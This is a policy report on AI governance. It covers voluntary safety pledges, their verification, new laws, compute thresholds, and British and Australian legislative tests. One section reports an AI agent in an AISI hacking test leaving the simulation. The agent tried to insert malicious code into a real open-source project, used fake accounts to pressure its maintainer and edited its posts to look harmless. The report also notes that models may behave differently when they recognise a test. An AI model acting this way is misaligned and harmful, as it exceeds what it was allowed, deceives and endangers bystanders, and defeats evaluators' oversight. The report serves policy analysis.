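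AI companies also had an incentive to leave images unmarked, because paying customers often prefer them that way. The EU and California passed the first laws in 2024, before Rijsbosch and colleagues or Indicator had measured adoption, so the companies' record on their pledges cannot have prompted those laws. The results later showed that adoption was far too low for a missing label to be good evidence that content was not made by AI.

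Compliance is unusually easy to verify, which strengthens the case for a law. Anyone can make an image, post it and see whether a label appears, without access to a company's systems. The harm from unmarked content is a weaker reason to legislate quickly, because it is spread thinly and hard to measure.

The European rules may be hard to apply because phones and editing programs now use AI to remove blemishes and sharpen pictures, and DLA Piper notes that the European code draws no precise line between such touch-ups and manipulation. Europe's lack of a specific duty on platforms may matter more. Suppose generators marked 90% of AI images and platforms labelled two-thirds of those, roughly the rate LinkedIn and Pinterest achieved in Indicator's second test. Viewers would see labels on 60% of AI images. That share would rise to 67% if generators marked every image, but to 81% if platforms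 instead labelled 90% of marked images.

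## Frontier model evaluations and safety pledges

Frontier models are much harder to check than image labels, because testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or break into a computer network on its own, takes specialists, weeks of work and usually the developer's cooperation. For two years, developers in the United States and Europe ran such tests, or let outsiders run them, mostly because they had promised to. Laws then began to make some of these promises legally binding, starting with the European Union's law in August 2025.

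### The White House and Seoul pledges

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. They promised security testing before release, partly by independent experts, according to the announcement reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They also promised to share information about risks, report what their systems can and cannot do, reward outsiders who find flaws, and mark AI-made content. They would protect their model weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The other two commitments were to study AI's risks to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

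The White House presented the pledges as a step towards law, promising an executive order and bipartisan legislation in the same announcement. The companies said they would keep the pledges until regulations covered the same issues. But the July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose next model was slightly weaker than the market leader had promised almost nothing about it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

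Governments also set up institutes to do some of the testing. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to Britain's new institute before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has since tested many models, but it depends on agreements with the developers.

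In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to define intolerable risks and to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, explaining how they would keep risks below their thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the text, which says that "in the extreme" a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had signed by February 2025.

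A safety framework usually ties safeguards to test results. Anthropic's, for example, requires a model that might help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon to have filters on both questions and answers and stronger protection against theft. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 11 other companies that had published one by early 2026. On that count, at least four of the original sixteen Seoul signatories had not.

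### Checking the promises

A year after the pledge, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that most companies were technically keeping most of their commitments, though often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders who reported flaws, but excluded ways of tricking a model into helping with misuse. The pledge was vague enough that these schemes arguably satisfied it. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the pledge mentioned this. Companies also published few results, so outsiders could not tell what their tests had covered.

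Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic check of whether companies kept their pledges, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledges, and scored all 16 companies on them. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

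The average score was 54% in the final version, compared with 52% in an earlier one. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators there, and no company met all three.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and it might have good reason not to publish, since the details could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have said more. Scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI content, in many cases because they made no images or audio that needed a mark. The companies may therefore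 have kept their word more or less than the 54% suggests.

Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may encourage good practice, or large companies with many researchers may publish more. The scores also cannot show whether a company would have acted the same way without a pledge. The researchers recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as fulfilment and require a public report, perhaps after six months.

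Some outside assessors have since seen much more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help its competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore have an independent opinion but cannot check most of the evidence behind it.

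Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. That would meet much of the criticism of earlier pledges, but Anthropic remains free to end the arrangement.

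### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The third version, published on 24 February 2026, does not include that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company could not build the strongest safeguards alone.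 It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that model weights could not currently be protected from the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic argued that if it paused and its rivals did not, less careful companies would take the lead. Such competition creates a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Whatever its rival does, each developer gains 1 by continuing, so both continue and get 1 instead of 3. A legal penalty of more than 1 for continuing would make pausing the better choice for both. But if the penalty applied to only one developer, that developer would pause and get 0 while its rival continued.

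Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They also point out that the promise had always been weaker than it looked, since a footnote in the second version let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones.

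Their first reaction was still negative, because the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and because other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They became more positive after studying what replaced the promise. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals. An outside expert must review a risk report only if the model is highly capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report.

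The episode shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when it expects the commitment to become more burdensome. It does not show that Anthropic would have broken its promise, because Anthropic changed the policy before reaching a point where it had to pause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July 2026.

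### The July 2026 test incident

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems on the morning of 28 July 2026 through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, a standard test of hacking ability. It had given the agents internet access and, with the developers' agreement, switched off filters that normally block hacking.

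One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, sought help outside the simulation. It tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. When a volunteer maintainer questioned the code, the agent used fake accounts to press for approval and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

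AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and then reviewed every one.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the test | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The institute found no resulting harm, though it said several cases had come close. It accepted part of the blame because in some runs a faulty instruction made the exercise look impossible by legitimate means, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The nine Mythos runs are also not independent evidence, since some agents built on what others had left behind.

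AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI (2026) replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person not involved in the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test, which would make future results harder to trust.

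Tests like this can show that a model is capable of bad conduct much more easily than they can rule it out. If a model misbehaved in only one run in 100, a tester who ran it 43 times would have about a 65% chance of seeing no misbehavior (0.99<sup>43</sup>). A company that reports a clean result needs to say how many runs it made and under what conditions.

The incident supports arguments both for and against legislation. Voluntary testing uncovered the behaviour, and the institute told the public within about a week. But the institute chose to publish, and its access to the models depended on the companies.

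### The pledges that became law

The European Union and three American states have each made some of the pledges binding.

| Law | Start | Former pledges that now bind | Still voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Testing models, reducing severe risks, securing weights, reporting serious incidents | Signing the code of practice |
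| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publishing a safety framework and following it, reporting on new models, reporting critical incidents | Outside testing, and how strict the framework is |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publishing a safety framework, reporting critical incidents | How strict the framework is |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Independent checks, through an annual audit | Outside audits until 2028 |

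The European law requires the most of developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the dangers. They must also secure the model and its equipment, which companies had already pledged to do but had disclosed less about than any other pledge. For a large company, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for breaking the rules on marking AI content.

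Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's July 2025 code of practice agree to write a safety framework and send the Commission a report on each model. Signing is optional, as with the later code on marking AI content, but companies must meet the legal duties the code details whether or not they sign. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatories propose their own limits for acceptable risk, though the Commission can challenge those limits.

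California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, explain how it secures its unreleased weights, and disclose how much it uses outside testers. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. It must also follow its own framework, so the state attorney general can enforce what were previously voluntary commitments. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, that is 0.01% of sales, while the maximum European fine would be about $300 million.

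SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping a promise to pause. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy probably remains voluntary.

New York's law closely follows California's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the New York law will cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

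The most demanding Seoul promise is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high. None of the three state laws includes a general ban on doing so. The EU comes closer because the Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

Incident reporting has gaps too. SB 53 mostly counts an event as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The agent in AISI's test deceived a stranger and hurt nobody, so California would probably not have required a report even if Anthropic had run the test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison of the Californian and European rules that found no duty to report near misses.

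Elsewhere, the pledges have mostly remained voluntary. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty requires developers to evaluate their models, and almost every public body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on its findings. A review of 24 countries by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, similarly found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for sharing information about incidents and near misses.

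### Compute thresholds as triggers

Legislators chose compute thresholds to determine which models each of these laws covers. California's and New York's laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. President Biden had used the higher figure in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked.

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each completing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, would reach the European threshold in about 12 days and the American threshold in about 116. In 2023 the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations exceeded the training compute of every model on the market, so it seemed a sensible way to cover only the next generation.

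Developers have since learned to train capable models with less compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Regulators who relied on outside estimates would therefore have wrongly placed some models above the threshold.

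The comparison with California's figure seems fair. SB 53 counts the first stage of training as well as later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The forum user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that an Anthropic researcher confirmed that the company's figure also includes those later stages. Another user replied that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could have used more.

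SB 53's main duties apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A developer that has trained such a model must publish a framework for it, but a model trained with less compute can fall outside the framework and need no report before release, even if it is nearly as capable or more capable. Anthropic has said that it meets the law's requirements, and a company may choose to apply its framework to every model, but the law itself may leave out some of the most capable models on the market. The EU's lower compute threshold probably covers more of them, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or reach to be great enough.

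Any fixed compute threshold will become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations this year would take 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, which is below the European threshold as well. Newsom raised a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed a stricter Californian bill, partly because small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. SB 53 requires a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass any changes.

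Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed basing limits on a model's pretraining loss instead of the effort that went into the model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a newly trained model predicts the next piece of a text. Companies would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of what they know about writing code and solving scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

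Another option is to regulate the company. A developer with enough chips to train many models would stay covered even if each model used less compute than expected, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The American laws already partly do this by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. A revenue test misses a well-funded start-up that has not sold anything yet, so a threshold based on total spending or computing power might work better.

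Compute is still useful as a first filter. A threshold that triggers only a notice to the regulator can be set low, because a false alarm does little harm and the regulator can then ask for test results. A compute threshold is much less reliable for deciding which models are dangerous enough to restrict.

### The federal bills and Amodei's plan

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor.

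One of the main proposals, the FRONTIER Act, began in July as a bipartisan bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. It based developers' duties on their size and required risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) notes that it also aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of the original, has since published a revised version.

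By early December there were three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- **The revised FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
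- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. This is a licence of the kind the FDA uses for medical devices.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

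The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would suit a case like the British incident, in which a model attacked a bystander. It would be hard, though, to decide who should pay when the developer supplied the model but a government institute switched off its filters and connected it to the internet.

The White House has meanwhile acted without Congress. Its task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. A statute would still matter, because a president can abandon an executive policy as quickly as Trump abandoned Biden's order.

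In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His plan addresses a weakness that Williams and Freund had identified in February. They wrote that a company that cites its rivals' behaviour as its reason for dropping a promise should push harder for rules that bind them all.

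### Capture, waiting and weakness

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that the leading companies will shape rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Evaluators, audits and approvals cost a small developer about as much as a large one, and the companies that already have safety teams would adapt most easily.

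A bill's details matter more than its supporters' motives. Revenue thresholds and duties that rise with a developer's size protect newcomers, and a mandatory wait would slow the leader at least as much as the companies behind it. Sacks's charge would be much stronger against a licence that applied to every developer, or against standards that the largest companies wrote themselves. A regulator that recruited most of its experts from a handful of laboratories would also be at risk of capture, whatever the terms of the statute.

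A stronger argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to write the rule. Anthropic, with full access to its own models, could not tell whether they had crossed its threshold for biological risk. A statute that relied on the same tests could block harmless models or approve dangerous ones. Kaplan's figures showed that the 10<sup>26</sup> compute threshold was missing important models only three years after it was set. Schwab and colleagues also cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that Europe's law has faltered because of repeated delays and the political difficulty of enforcing it against frontier developers.

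These are good reasons not to fix a precise safety standard in a statute now, but weaker reasons to leave disclosure voluntary. As the earlier example of a risky product showed, waiting is worthwhile only if it produces evidence, and the companies hold much of the evidence. Anthropic gave METR access, but the public could not see most of what METR thought important, and other developers need not give outsiders any access. The possible harm also falls under Gunningham and Sinclair's exception for catastrophes.

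Other critics think that the proposals and existing laws ask too little. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that government should set the safety standards. They asked for mandatory independent audits and for Congress to leave strong state laws in place. Like Sacks, they are suspicious of rules shaped by companies, but unlike him, they conclude that the rules must be stricter.

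Their complaint fits SB 53 well, since a company with a vague framework has few commitments to break. It also fits the revised FRONTIER Act, which has no binding standards. It fits the MONITOR Act less well, because a regulator that must approve each release has to decide what is safe enough. That regulator would face the same scientific uncertainty as Anthropic, with less knowledge of the model. If it had too few experts, it might approve almost everything or delay models for reasons it could not explain. An agency could start by requiring tests and audits, then tighten its standards as results came in, if the statute allowed it.

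### Why verification decided the case

The strongest reason to replace the frontier pledges with law was that they were hard to verify. Every leading American developer had signed at the White House or in Seoul, though Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among the original sixteen signatories in Seoul. But even after careful research, Wang and colleagues could establish only what the signatories had published. A pledge to test a model is worth little to the public if the company chooses the test, runs it and decides whether to release the result.

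The promise to pause training was especially fragile because of competition. A company that stops training alone may lose its position, while publishing a risk report puts it at little disadvantage. Legislators have so far mostly made the easier promises binding, leaving the hardest one to companies that have a strong reason not to keep it.

The reason for that choice is that governments can easily check whether a company has published a framework or reported on time, but have no agreed way to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, a California prosecutor who wants to show that a company broke its own framework will need evidence held mostly inside the company, and may depend on an employee willing to supply it.

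## Britain and Australia: two published tests for legislating

In February 2024 the British government listed the conditions under which it would consider binding rules for the most capable AI models, but ministers have since made their decisions about legislation with little reference to those conditions. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, proposed a test for any law written specifically for AI. The Australian government dropped its plans for an AI law, as the test implied it should.

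### Paragraph 76

DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) was the reply of Britain's science and technology department to a consultation on its AI white paper. The Conservative government of the day wanted existing regulators to handle most AI within their own fields. It treated highly capable general-purpose models as a possible exception, because they are used across the economy and fit within no single regulator's remit. DSIT expected every country to legislate eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured". Paragraph 76 set out what would have to be true first:

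1. Existing measures no longer control the risk adequately.
2. The government has identified targeted measures that would reduce it.
3. The government is not sufficiently confident that all relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
4. Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risk effectively.
5. The government is confident that a mandate would significantly reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

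Most of this overlaps with the seven questions, but it leaves out severity, so as written a government would need the same proof for a nuisance as for a catastrophe. It also leaves out verification, so a pledge could count as working even if no outsider could check it.

None of the conditions includes a number or a date, and the government that wrote the test was also the only one to decide whether it had been met. A trigger with a number and a deadline would have removed some of that discretion. For example, ministers could have promised a bill if, by the end of 2025, AISI had tested fewer than nine of the ten most capable models before their release.

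Requiring all five conditions also makes the test hard to meet. If ministers were 80% sure of each one, and the conditions were unrelated, they would be only 33% sure that all five held (0.8<sup>5</sup>). The conditions overlap, so the real figure would be higher, but it could not exceed 80%.

### What British governments did next

Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. No bill had followed by September 2026, according to *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (Heaton, 2026), a technology consultant's summary. The Guardian reported that month that plans for compulsory testing before release had lapsed.

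Pressure to act grew that September, when members of the House of Lords asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Ministers were already exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave mixed signals. In a letter to a Commons committee on 23 September, he kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026), but at the Labour conference he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

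In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their products. Narayan announced work on a government response to serious incidents involving AI agents, and said ministers might strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, including by finding a way to identify and report near misses. Narayan did not mention paragraph 76 or its conditions.

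A week later the government tabled a new clause for that Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause would help the government understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The details would follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, read it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On this reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order developers to test their own models and punish those that refused. The developer of a model used by an energy company could also fall under the Bill as a critical supplier. The two accounts may be compatible, since a government can take a broad power and say it plans to use it narrowly. Smith's complaint about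 procedure is harder to answer, because ministers added the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine it.

On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, published a much longer list of things to fix. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law and recommended ways to close each one. Less than three weeks later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports two reasons: Britain might lose access to the best models, and no country could pass such a law alone.

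### Applying the conditions to the evidence

**Existing measures.** Ministers have nearly conceded that the first condition is met, since Narayan justified doing more by saying that companies' own assessments were not enough. During AISI's July test, an agent got past the institute's precautions and attacked a real software project, which is further evidence. But no threshold defines "adequate", so a minister could accept all of this and still say the condition was unmet.

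**Targeted measures.** This condition was hard to meet in early 2024, because hardly any government had rules for frontier models that Britain could copy. Rules in the European Union or an American state now at least partly cover eight of the committee's ten gaps.

| Gap in British law | Closest rule in the EU or an American state |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | None; the EU lets companies propose their own limits |
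| Statutory powers of access to models | EU: the Commission can demand access to evaluate a model |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Illinois: annual audits from 2028 |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | EU, in part: developers must secure models and equipment |
| Safety evidence before release | EU and California, in part: reports on new models |
| Incident reporting | EU and California |
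| Power to restrict or halt a release | EU |
| Stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | None |
| Liability and redress | EU, in part: product-liability rules that cover software, from December 2026 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California |

The two gaps with no counterpart are among the most important. Without an agreed level of acceptable risk, a regulator that can halt a release has no clear basis for doing so. Irreversible release is mainly a concern with open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

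**Voluntary measures.** The third condition is the easiest to meet because the word "all" means that one important developer that can't be relied on is enough, and the evidence from the White House and Seoul pledges suggests there are several. DSIT warned in 2024 that competition might pull companies' commercial incentives away from the public good. Narayan's statement also described weeks of talks with developers and the American government to "retain access" for AISI to unreleased models. The talks succeeded, and the institute was soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but a legal right of access would have made them unnecessary.

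**Existing powers.** DSIT wrote in 2024 that developers of the most capable models had the least clear legal responsibilities and were the least covered by existing regulation. In its example, a fictional accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that another company built on a foreign developer's model. If the tool discriminates, equality law usually holds the accountancy firm responsible, though it is the least able to fix the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights made the same complaint in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calling the law "patchy and confused" and objecting that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

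Narayan argues, on the other side, that copyright law already makes it illegal to train a frontier model in Britain. According to Breese, the lawyer John Buyers thinks this overstates English law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners, but this is not a ban on dangerous models. Copyright law also does not address models trained lawfully or abroad.

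**Effects on innovation.** Reynolds's case against a law rests almost entirely on the fifth condition. The best available figures, from GovAI and cited by Smith, show that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law, so most of its 7% must have other causes. If the EU's AI Act caused the whole difference, a British copy of it would affect about four more releases per hundred. The effect could be smaller, because the EU has other digital laws that Britain lacks. It could also matter more than the percentage suggests, because a minor product counts the same as a model that British companies need to find flaws in their software before attackers do.

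Officials also fear that a new regulator could lose AISI its early access to American models, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. That would be a serious loss, since Britain would then learn about new dangers at the same time as everyone else. But the fear also weakens the case for relying on voluntary access. If developers would stop cooperating because Parliament passed a law they disliked, the government cannot be confident that they would keep cooperating after AISI published a finding they disliked.

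The first four conditions therefore appear to be met, and the fifth depends on which law ministers have in mind. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection would add little burden for companies that already face similar duties in California, and developers seem unlikely to leave Britain over them. Requiring a licence for every release is much more likely to cause delays. Reynolds discussed regulation as a single package, and so applied an objection that fits the most burdensome measures to the least burdensome ones too.

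### Australia's last-resort test

Australia first proposed a law and then adopted a reason not to pass it. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Companies would have had to manage risks, test their systems before and after release, ensure that a person could intervene, tell people when they were dealing with AI and let them challenge its decisions. They would also have had to keep records and have their compliance assessed.

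The guardrails would have applied to uses that could seriously affect someone's rights, health or legal position. They would also have applied to general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses. Husic's department offered three ways to put the guardrails into law: amend existing statutes one by one, pass a framework law to guide those amendments, or pass a single AI act. In the meantime it published a voluntary standard with almost the same ten guardrails.

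The Productivity Commission opposed the plan in an interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). It argued that most AI harms were familiar ones that existing law already addressed, and that badly designed rules could cost Australia part of the A$116 billion it expected AI to add to the economy over a decade. It recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had reviewed existing laws for gaps. Even then, it would allow AI-specific rules only as a last resort, where existing regulatory frameworks could not be adapted well enough to deal with the harm and technology-neutral rules, which apply whatever tool a person uses, were also not feasible.

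Sexual deepfakes show how the test can work well. In 2024 the Australian Parliament amended the federal criminal code to punish people who share sexual images of an adult without consent, whether the images are real or made with technology. The amendment did not need a definition of AI, and it will still apply if offenders change tools.

The National AI Plan, published in December 2025, followed the Commission's approach. It left out the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to test models and advise the regulators. The test's influence on the plan is hard to judge, because Husic had lost his post that May and his successors may have preferred lighter rules anyway. Husic went on to call for an economy-wide AI act as a backbencher.

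The Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit that researches responsible AI, objected to the last-resort test. One good reason to object is that the test suits general-purpose models poorly. Most existing frameworks govern a particular activity, such as lending or medicine, so each covers only some uses of a model that people use for both. DSIT had reached that conclusion about British law before the Commission wrote its test.

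Another difficulty arose in 2026, when, according to reports Breese mentions, AI agents built by American laboratories carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Breaking into a computer is a crime in Australia whatever the tool, so the law already looks technology-neutral. But a prosecutor normally has to show that a person meant to break in or was reckless about it, and when an agent exceeds its instructions there may be no such person. Parliament could make companies legally responsible for whatever their software does, without mentioning AI, but that rule would also cover the maker of every faulty accounting program. A law limited to AI agents would be narrower and less of a burden on most businesses, yet the Commission's test ranks it last.

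### Where the burden of proof falls

Paragraph 76 concerns whether to have binding rules at all for the most capable models, while the Commission's test concerns what kind of binding rule to have. An amendment to consumer or privacy law is still legislation, so an Australian minister could pass several new statutes and satisfy the Commission, provided that none of them singled out AI.

In Britain, supporters of a law carry most of the burden of proof. They have to show that current measures fall short, that a better one exists and that it would not unduly harm innovation. Only the condition on voluntary measures favours them, because doubt about companies is enough to meet it. If neither side can prove its case, developers of frontier models continue to have few legal duties.

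Supporters of an AI law have fewer things to prove in Australia than in Britain, but they must show that no adaptation of existing law would be sufficient. This is hard to prove because an opponent can nearly always suggest another amendment. Failing to prove it does less harm where the general law already covers the problem, as with sexual deepfakes. It does more harm with frontier models, because the general law covers them poorly and the gap review that might show this has to come first. Australia was slow to replace its telecoms code, which is a reason to set deadlines for such reviews.

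Neither test requires less proof when the possible harm is larger. They should, because a larger possible harm justifies a rule even when the harm is much less likely, as the earlier example of a risky product showed.

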